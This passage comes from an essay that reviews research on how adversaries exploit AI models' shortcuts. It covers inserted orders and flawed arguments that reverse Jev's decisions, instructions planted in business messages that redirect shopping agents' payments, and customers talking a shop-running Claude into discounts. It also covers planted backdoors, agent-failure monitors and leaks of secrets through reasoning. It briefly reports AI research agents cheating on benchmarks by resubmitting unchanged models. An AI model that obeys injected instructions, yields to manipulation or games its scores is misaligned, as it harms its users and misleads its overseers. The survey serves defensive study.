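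The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of the questions correctly on a single try. The questions came in groups of four variants, and the researchers also measured how often a model was consistently right across repeated tries and all four variants in a group. By this stricter standard, the same five models averaged 85.8 percent, although each could solve every group at least some of the time.

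An error that comes and goes makes little difference to a person who asks once, but an adversary may be able to ask many times. If a model errs independently on 3 percent of tries, the chance of at least one error in 100 tries is

1 − 0.97^100 ≈ 95 percent

How much an adversary can gain from a model's occasional errors depends on what each try costs and whether the adversary can keep the favorable answers and discard the rest. If the model errs 3 times in 100, a seller who can submit the same offer 100 times needs the buyer to accept it only once, while someone betting against the model's answers loses the 97 bets where it is right.

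Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. If the model failed to detect steam in the picture, more reasoning will not reveal it. Here again, a lack of computation when answering does not seem to be the main problem, though a model that spent more computation on the image itself might do better.

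The results are weak evidence of how often models err in ordinary use, because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong, and looked for failures that people would find absurd. An adversary would also choose questions that a model gets wrong, but would need errors they could gain from.

### Reversing a correct decision

Some AI systems make decisions that other programs carry out automatically, which gives an adversary more to gain. Jev, a model from TypeSafe, returns a probability, a level on a scale, or one of several options instead of text, usually with a measure of its confidence. A company might use such a model to sort support requests or to decide whether to approve a claim, where the person making the claim writes some of the text the model judges.

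*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often changes to that text could turn Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. Across 12 kinds of change, 46.3 percent of the decisions became wrong, though the rate varied greatly with the kind of change. Resending the original requests unchanged produced wrong answers only 0.17 percent of the time, so random variation explains almost none of the effect.

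| Change | Correct decisions reversed |
|---|---|
| Listing the options in a different order | 2.4% |
| Paraphrasing a sentence | 8.0% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 9.1% |
| Adding someone's opinion about the answer | 57.5% |
| Adding a flawed argument for a wrong answer | 77.2% |
| Adding an order to give a wrong answer | 92.0% |

Jev was therefore fairly stable when the same information came in different words, but easy to mislead with a bad argument. The overall figure of 46.3 percent depends on the mix of changes the researchers chose, so it is not the chance that a typical attack would succeed. They counted only changes judged to leave the correct answer the same. AI reviewers made most of these judgements, and some may be wrong.

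Hu and colleagues gave eight other models the altered requests they had developed against Jev, including those that had failed to mislead it. Without further adjustment, the requests reversed 34 to 52 percent of the other models' correct decisions. An adversary might therefore practice on one model and use the results against another, as players did with the ring attack in Go. In the one pair of models that allowed a comparison, the version with extra training and reasoning reversed its decisions 2.6 percentage points more often than the version without them, entirely because it followed inserted orders more readily.

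A company can limit the damage by acting only on decisions the model is confident about. Hu and colleagues tested this with a confidence threshold of 0.8, using questions that Jev had originally answered correctly and confidently. After the changes, 41.3 percent of the decisions fell below the threshold and would have gone to a person. Of those still above it, 23.5 percent were wrong. The share of all these requests that led to a wrong automatic action was therefore

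0.587 × 0.235 ≈ 13.8 percent

Suppose each wrong action earned an adversary $500 and each attempt cost $20. The average gain would be 0.138 × $500 − $20, or $49 per attempt, so the adversary could profit even though most attempts failed. If a wrong action earned only $100, the adversary would lose about $6 per attempt. The experiment measured reversed decisions, but not what an adversary would earn or spend, or how long the adversary could continue before the company noticed.

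Still, this comes closer to exploitation than the car-wash question does. The person writing the text could have an interest in the decision, and when a change was meant to produce a particular wrong answer, Jev gave that answer 64.5 percent of the time. The same changes worked repeatedly and on several models. A company that used such a model to approve payments would have good reason to expect attempts to manipulate it.

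### Telling a model about an adversary

The models in these tests got no warning that someone might be trying to mislead them. *Robust Is Salient* (Huynh, 2026) tested whether such a warning changes what models do, using a task based on the board game *Deception: Murder in Hong Kong*. A speaker knows which of 100 possible pairs of objects is correct and can give a listener only one hint from a short list. An adversary who also knows the answer then argues for whichever wrong pair the hint makes most plausible.

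The adversary changes what makes a hint good. Let L be the probability that a listener would give the correct pair after the hint, and M the probability of the most plausible wrong pair. If the adversary can multiply the weight of that wrong pair by s, the listener chooses correctly with probability

L / (1 + M(s − 1))

Suppose one hint gives the correct pair a probability of 30 percent and its closest rival 25 percent. A second hint gives them 24 and 6 percent. Without an adversary, s is 1 and the first hint is better. If the adversary can multiply the rival's weight by 5, the first hint works with probability 0.30 / (1 + 0.25 × 4) = 15 percent, and the second with probability 0.24 / (1 + 0.06 × 4), or about 19 percent. A good speaker would therefore switch to the second hint, because it gives the rival less weight for the adversary to multiply.

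Huynh told seven small language models about the adversary in two different ways. Depending on the model and the wording, a model changed its choice on 30 to 77 of 108 items. Repeating the original prompt had produced the same choice every time, so the added text had an effect.

That doesn't mean the models were defending against the adversary. In 11 of the 14 comparisons, Huynh could not distinguish the effect from that of a neutral sentence in the same place. The models also changed many choices on other items where the adversary made no difference to the best hint.

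Huynh's main finding was a deeper problem with the design. On all 108 items, the best hint against a strong adversary was also the one that best described the correct pair. A model would therefore choose the same hint whether it worked out the adversary's reply or ignored the adversary and used the shortcut of picking the best description, so the experiment could not show whether the warning led to better reasoning. It does show that a simple shortcut can be the best defense in a particular environment, even against an informed opponent. All seven models had 8 billion adjustable numbers or fewer, so much larger ones may respond differently.

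### AI agents in markets and shops

Markets are a more direct test, because an agent that can be misled may pay too much or buy from the wrong seller. For example, the best-seller label that influenced GPT-4o's choices in an earlier experiment could help a seller on every sale to such an agent, unless rivals used the label too.

In November 2025, Microsoft researchers released *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market in which some AI agents shop on behalf of customers and others represent businesses. The shopping agents tended to accept the first offer they received, which saved them the work of comparing offers but let businesses gain far more by answering quickly than by offering something better.

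The researchers also let some businesses try to manipulate the shoppers. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all the attempts, while GPT-4o and two smaller models sent all their payments to the manipulative business when it inserted instructions into its messages. The payments were simulated, but the business that caused the error received them, and the method worked on one customer after another. This is better evidence of a repeatable gain than a wrong answer to a puzzle, though it doesn't account for the cost of finding the method or the chance that customers would stop using a shopping agent that served them badly.

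In *Project Vend*, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop with real money in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers, most of whom worked at Anthropic. It lost money. Customers talked it into giving them discount codes and even free goods, and it sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also did not take up a customer's offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost about $15.

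The discounts fit the definition of exploitation fairly well. Customers needed only a few messages to get one, and the same kind of request kept working. After an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers qualified for the staff discount, the model announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but it was offering them again within days. Most of the people whose preference reversals were exploited in the laboratory learned faster. However, the losses were small and many customers were testing the model for fun, so we can't tell from the experiment how such a shop would fare against people who exploited its mistakes for a living.

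Limited computing power is again an unlikely cause, because it takes only one comparison to see that a cube should not be sold for less than it cost. Anthropic suggested that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to customers' requests.

In a second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, the shop ran on newer Claude models with better tools for tracking stock and costs. The model also had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. The shop then rarely had a losing week, although customers could still talk the model into some bad decisions. Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures together, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the improvement. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a version of the shop in their newsroom that year, they persuaded the model to give away much of the stock, and the shop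 lost hundreds of dollars.

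## When shortcuts can be found and repaired

Anthropic's shop did much better after the company overhauled it. If repairs like this are easy and lasting, premise 5 fails, because the agent or its developers can fix a shortcut before anyone profits from it. The difficulty of a repair depends on what went wrong.

### Noticing, suppressing and replacing an error

In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich (2020) writes that people can avoid the errors in the classic psychology tasks only if they notice that their first answer may be wrong, suppress it while they look for another, and know a method that gives a better one. He calls this knowledge *mindware*.

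Noticing that a first answer conflicts with a rule and suppressing that answer both depend on mindware. Someone who has never learned the conjunction rule sees no conflict in judging Linda more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. Someone who has learned it a little could work out the right answer but may not think to try. With more practice people notice the conflict, though they may still go with their first answer. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould knew that the longer statement about Linda was less probable, yet he kept feeling that she couldn't just be a bank teller. After enough practice people apply the rule automatically and no longer have a wrong first answer to suppress.

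People sometimes register a conflict without acting on it. Stanovich cites experiments by Wim De Neys and others in which people who gave the wrong answer still showed signs of conflict in their slower responses, brain activity and bodily arousal.

An adversary will try to keep its target from noticing that a shortcut will fail. Stanovich points out that an intelligence test makes it obvious that quick intuition isn't enough, while the classic tasks invite an intuitive answer and give no warning. A seller with a misleading offer gives no warning either. When traders exploited people's preference reversals, the victims got their warning from the losses.

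Language models can fail in the same ways. Llama 4 Scout did better on questions like the car-wash one when the questions stated the requirement outright, so it could often use the requirement but had failed to identify it. The models tested on pictures of steaming mugs more likely lacked a good enough method, since extra reasoning helped little.

### Switching heuristics when the game changes

People can also switch to a shortcut that suits a new situation. In *Rational Heuristics for One-Shot Games*, Callaway, Griffiths and Karreskog Rehbinder (2023) tested whether experience with one kind of game changes how people play another. They had 600 people play 50 different games online, each game once, with randomly chosen partners. For half of the groups, the two players' payoffs had a correlation of 0.9, so what was good for one was usually good for the other. For the rest, the correlation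 was −0.9.

From the 31st round on, everyone also played the same four comparison games. In each, one outcome was best for the pair, but aiming for it risked a very low payoff. The table shows how many people aimed for it and the average payoff in each game.

| Comparison game | Aimed for the best joint outcome: common interests | Competing interests | Average payoff: common interests | Competing interests |
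|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 25% | 5.09 | 3.64 |
| 2 | 53% | 34% | 5.52 | 4.04 |
| 3 | 62% | 32% | 5.00 | 4.31 |
| 4 | 58% | 21% | 5.19 | 3.42 |

Callaway and colleagues explain this with a theory in which people use the heuristics that best balance payoff against mental effort in the games they usually meet. Looking for an outcome that suits both players works well when their interests coincide, but looking for an action with a high guaranteed payoff is better when their interests conflict. A model based on this theory predicted the most common action 88 percent of the time, compared with 80 percent for a standard model of strategic reasoning.

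The theory also implies that people will make predictable errors when they meet a new kind of game. In Game 2, a prisoner's dilemma with an extra, useless action, the common-interests players cooperated more and did well among themselves. But an outsider who always cheated would have averaged about 6.2 points against them, compared with 5.0 against the other players.

An adversary could therefore offer a run of friendly games to build a habit and then change the game, much as the adversary in the trust experiment repaid generously at first. Callaway and colleagues compared people with different histories but never moved anyone from one environment to the other, so we don't know how much people would lose before they dropped the habit.

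### Repairing a model from the inside

Developers can look inside a neural network to find where an error starts. Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) did this in *Fragile Reasoning* with three small language models and 677 school math problems. They changed the names in a problem or rewrote a number in another form, such as "5 dollars" for "$5". Each model solved the original but failed the reworded version on between 28.8 and 45.1 percent of the problems.

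To locate the fault, the researchers ran a model on the reworded problem and replaced part of its internal state, one layer at a time, with the matching part from its run on the original problem. This restored the right answer in 43 of 60 failures for Llama-3-8B, but in only 3 of 60 for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama's faults were therefore mostly *localized*, while the other models' faults seemed to involve many layers.

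Swapping in the original state can diagnose a fault but can't serve as a repair, because it requires a version of the problem that the model can already solve. Han and colleagues therefore calculated the average difference between a model's internal states on original and reworded problems, and used it to try to correct the model's later answers. They also tried retraining selected layers. The best repair fixed 12.2 percent of failures in Llama, 7.2 percent in Qwen and 5.2 percent in Mistral.

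This fits the idea that localized faults are easier to repair, but the evidence is weak. Each type of fault appeared in only one model, so some other difference between the models could explain the result. Llama's higher repair rate (27 of 222 failures, against 14 of 195 for Qwen) could also be due to chance. Even in Llama, nearly nine out of ten failures remained unrepaired although the fault's location was known.

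### Checks outside the model

A separate program can detect an error that the model misses. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared two kinds of program that track AI agents as they collect figures with software tools and report a total. A *behavioral monitor* learns the pattern of successful runs and raises an alarm when an agent's text, actions or uncertainty depart from it. A fixed check adds up the figures the agent received and compares the result with the agent's total. A further check confirms that the agent looked up everything the task required.

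| Method | Failures caught | False alarms in 63 successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Recomputing the total | 60% | 0 |
| Recomputing the total and confirming every lookup | 96% | 0 |
| Behavioral monitor | 54% | 11 |

Dubey had written the checks after looking at failures in these same runs, which gave the checks an advantage. On 120 new runs, the unchanged checks caught 54 percent of failures by recomputing totals and 93 percent with the lookup check, again without a false alarm.

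False alarms matter most when failures are rare. If 50 of 1,000 runs fail, the monitor would catch about 27 of the failures and raise about 166 false alarms. The two checks would catch about 47. They raised no false alarms in 127 successful runs across the two tests, though their true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2 percent.

When a check found an error, Dubey had the agent resume from the last point at which it was collecting facts. Retrying without feedback fixed 16 percent of the failures. Telling the agent which check it had failed fixed 45 percent and raised the share of successful runs from 52 to 73 percent. Adding details of the error, which often included the correct total, fixed only 36 percent. The agents could apparently do the arithmetic when prompted to recheck it.

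The checks suit tasks with a known structure, and they can't detect a number that is plausible but false. If a seller's website lists the wrong price, the agent's total will still match the figures it received. Catching the error requires another source, such as the invoice. Similarly, proof checkers can't verify that a formal statement is the one people meant.

### Automated repair of known failures

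AI systems can now do much of the repair work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of AI agents try to fix ten failures in small open models, including deception, following instructions hidden in documents, and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs. The agents read earlier research, proposed training methods, tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared the results.

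Chen and colleagues measured progress on each benchmark, or standard test, by the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

Raising a score from 60 to 80 out of 100 closes half the gap to a perfect score. The agents had to raise scores on several benchmarks, and a method received zero overall if it left any of those scores unimproved. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general ability.

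For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents never saw. Training against only one benchmark did not produce improvements that carried over, much as practicing on some ring positions did not protect KataGo from others.

The agents' best methods also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures the researchers worked on, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts and was probably partly due to luck. The repairs were also partial. In trial runs on giving in to users, the full system closed less than 30 percent of the gap.

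These methods start after someone has noticed a failure and built tests for it. Chen and colleagues list unknown and rare failures as a main obstacle, because the agents have no score to improve for these. The agents can also exploit shortcuts themselves. They cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting an unchanged model to get a better score by chance.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that when research results are hard to check, AI agents and human reviewers are more likely to miss the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

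### More computation before answering

If shortcuts come from too little computation, letting a model reason for longer should make it harder to exploit. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. They gave the models math problems with a marked passage to ignore, which an adversary wrote to make the model answer 42, for example, or add one to the correct answer. As the models spent more computation on reasoning, the success rate of many attacks fell toward zero, although the models had no special training against them.

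Reasoning helped less when the rule was unclear. With requests for harmful information, the adversary could often find wording that the policy did not clearly forbid. Zaremba and colleagues note that a model must be able to tell instructions from other text and know a suitable rule, and that extra reasoning helps only with applying the rule. In Stanovich's terms, extra reasoning can help a model suppress a bad answer but does not supply missing mindware.

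*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in 12 open models, tested with reasoning limits from 100 to 16,000 *tokens*, the word fragments that models produce. With more reasoning, the model QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35 percent of the instructions hidden in its input to about 75 percent. The models' resistance to openly harmful requests hardly changed.

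The benefit can reverse if the adversary can read the reasoning. Suppose a model has to keep a password secret, and each token carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing it. The chance of a leak somewhere in n tokens is

1 − 0.9999^n

If each reasoning token independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of revealing a secret, the chance of at least one leak is about 1 percent for 100 tokens and 80 percent for 16,000. In experiments, the share of tests in which R1-Qwen-14B kept secrets out of its reasoning fell by roughly 60 percent as the limit on reasoning tokens rose. Hiding the reasoning removes most of this risk, though Wu and colleagues warn that adversaries can sometimes reconstruct it.

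More reasoning also helps little when a model misperceives its input. When Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 on altered images, the maximum amount of reasoning reduced the attacks' success rate only from 46 to 39 percent. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) propose in *Get RICH or Die Scaling* that extra computation helps only if training has prepared the model for the kind of material in the attack. They tested three models on images altered to make the models repeat an insult written in the picture. Telling the models to ignore the writing made the attack much harder against the model with the most training on altered images. It made little difference for the model with less of this training and did not help the one with none.

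Reasoning still helps recent models resist attacks, but the gains can be small. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model succeeded against GPT-5.6-Terra in 19.4 percent of attempts at low reasoning effort, 18.3 percent at medium and 17.6 percent at high. In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) pressured nine reasoning models over several rounds of conversation. Most held to their answers better than ordinary models did, but misleading suggestions worked on all nine.

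Longer reasoning sometimes comes with more errors. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), models answered each question five times with distracting material in the prompt, and their longer answers were less accurate on every benchmark. The extra reasoning may not have caused the errors, since models may reason longer when they are already confused. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) reports similar declines in accuracy on tasks designed to produce them, but none on standard arithmetic tests.

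### When a robust rule is too hard to learn

Training may also fail to find a safer rule even if one exists. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons why small changes to an input can fool every known classifier:

- No robust classifier exists.
- Finding one takes too much data.
- Finding one takes too much computation.
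- Researchers have not yet found the right method.

Human vision suggests that robust classifiers for images exist. Bubeck and colleagues proved that under standard assumptions, finding one does not take much data, because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. Choosing among 2^100 classifiers takes about 100 times as many examples as choosing between two, but testing all 2^100 one by one is infeasible.

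A cleverer search might avoid testing every candidate, but Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where a large class of such searches also fails. A simple rule classifies ordinary inputs well, but small changes to those inputs can fool it. A robust classifier exists, and a moderate number of examples is enough in principle to identify it. Yet any method that learns only from averages over the data would need exponentially many averages to find it. Most known learning methods work this way, including the one developers use to train neural networks.

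This theorem is some of the best theoretical support for the idea that limited computation leads to exploitable shortcuts. The shortage of computation occurs during training, as it does in the search for a good toolbox of heuristics, so a faster processor when the model answers would not help. But the task is artificial, and the theorem does not show that recognizing ordinary photographs is hard in the same way.

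Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found another reason, which lies in the data. A *feature* is any pattern that a classifier can measure. Suppose one feature averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and another averages +0.1 for cats and −0.1 for dogs. Ordinary training uses both because both improve accuracy. But if an adversary can shift either one by 0.2 without anyone seeing a difference, the weaker feature will indicate the wrong animal, while the stronger one will still indicate the right one.

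To show that real image classifiers use such fragile features, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs very slightly so that a network misclassified them, then relabeled them to match the mistake. For example, a picture that people still saw as a dog might be labeled "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on unaltered ones from CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories. It classified 63.3 percent correctly, compared with 95.3 percent for ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also help to classify unaltered photographs.

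A fragile feature, like the office-equipment buyer's price cue, works until someone manipulates it. Removing it can reduce accuracy when nobody is attacking, though Ilyas and colleagues describe cases where a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. In a companion experiment, they removed most of the fragile features from the training pictures, and ordinary training then produced a much more robust classifier.

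Some weaknesses come from a blind spot in one particular network rather than from a useful feature. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes attacks that use such blind spots from those that use patterns in the data. Training a new network on the same data might remove a blind spot, but the new network would probably learn the useful fragile features again.

### Removing a fault without finding it

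A dishonest developer can also plant a fault. For example, a tax agency might buy a model that approves any fraudulent filing whose address follows a secret pattern. Some planted faults are provably undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions. Even so, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a user can sometimes remove a fault without detecting it.

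They illustrate the idea with a program P that adds and subtracts but makes mistakes. Suppose P gives only the last three digits of each answer and is wrong for 15 percent of inputs, scattered at random. An adversary knows that P gets 370 + 450 wrong and asks for that sum. Instead of asking P directly, the user picks a random number u and combines three other answers:

x + y = (x + u) + (y − u)

If u is 800, the last three digits of 370 + 800 are 170. Subtracting 800 from 450 gives −350, which counts as 650 when only the last three digits matter. Adding 170 and 650 gives 820, the correct answer. P answers all three questions correctly about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with 101 different random numbers and takes the most common result, that result will be right about 99 percent of the time.

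The adversary can choose the original question but cannot predict which questions the user will send to P. A more common defense, *randomized smoothing*, runs a model on many slightly altered copies of an input and combines the answers. This can protect a model without a planted fault against small changes to its input, but someone who plants a fault can also corrupt the answers to all nearby inputs.

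The method works only if P is right on most ordinary inputs and the correct answer for one input can be calculated from the answers for random other inputs. Goldwasser and colleagues prove results for tasks whose true answers are close to a weighted sum or a polynomial, and for some simple yes-or-no rules. KataGo plays most ordinary positions very well, but nobody knows a formula that gives the value of one Go position from the values of random others.

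### Tests in which the adversary responds

A defense that stops every known attack may only have taught adversaries to change their method. Under *adversarial training*, developers choose the model f that does best when an adversary makes the worst allowed change t to each input:

minimize over f: the average of max L(f(t(x)), y), over all changes t in a set T

Here L measures the error on an input x whose correct answer is y. Zaremba and colleagues point out that developers have to choose the set T before they know what adversaries will do. They compare the result to whack-a-mole, because developers train against known attacks and adversaries then find new ones. They also quote a 2024 talk by the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who said of the field that "we wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere".

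Each Go defense worked well until researchers trained a new adversary against it. Tests on new examples of a known failure cannot reveal this kind of weakness. Chen and colleagues used hidden benchmarks and simulated conversations, and Dubey used new tasks, but neither trained an adversary against the repaired system. In *Climbing the Hill*, the researchers trained the attacking model against GPT-5.6-Terra but did not retrain it for each level of reasoning effort. Doing so might further shrink the small benefit of extra reasoning.

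A more demanding test gives the adversary full knowledge of the defense and a budget to attack it, then compares the adversary's gains with its spending. Suppose a repair raises the cost of finding a new attack from $1,000 to $50,000. An AI agent that manages one $10,000 account is then safe from anyone who only wants the money, even though an attack exists. But if copies of the agent manage 100 such accounts, one attack could work on all of them and take up to $1 million.
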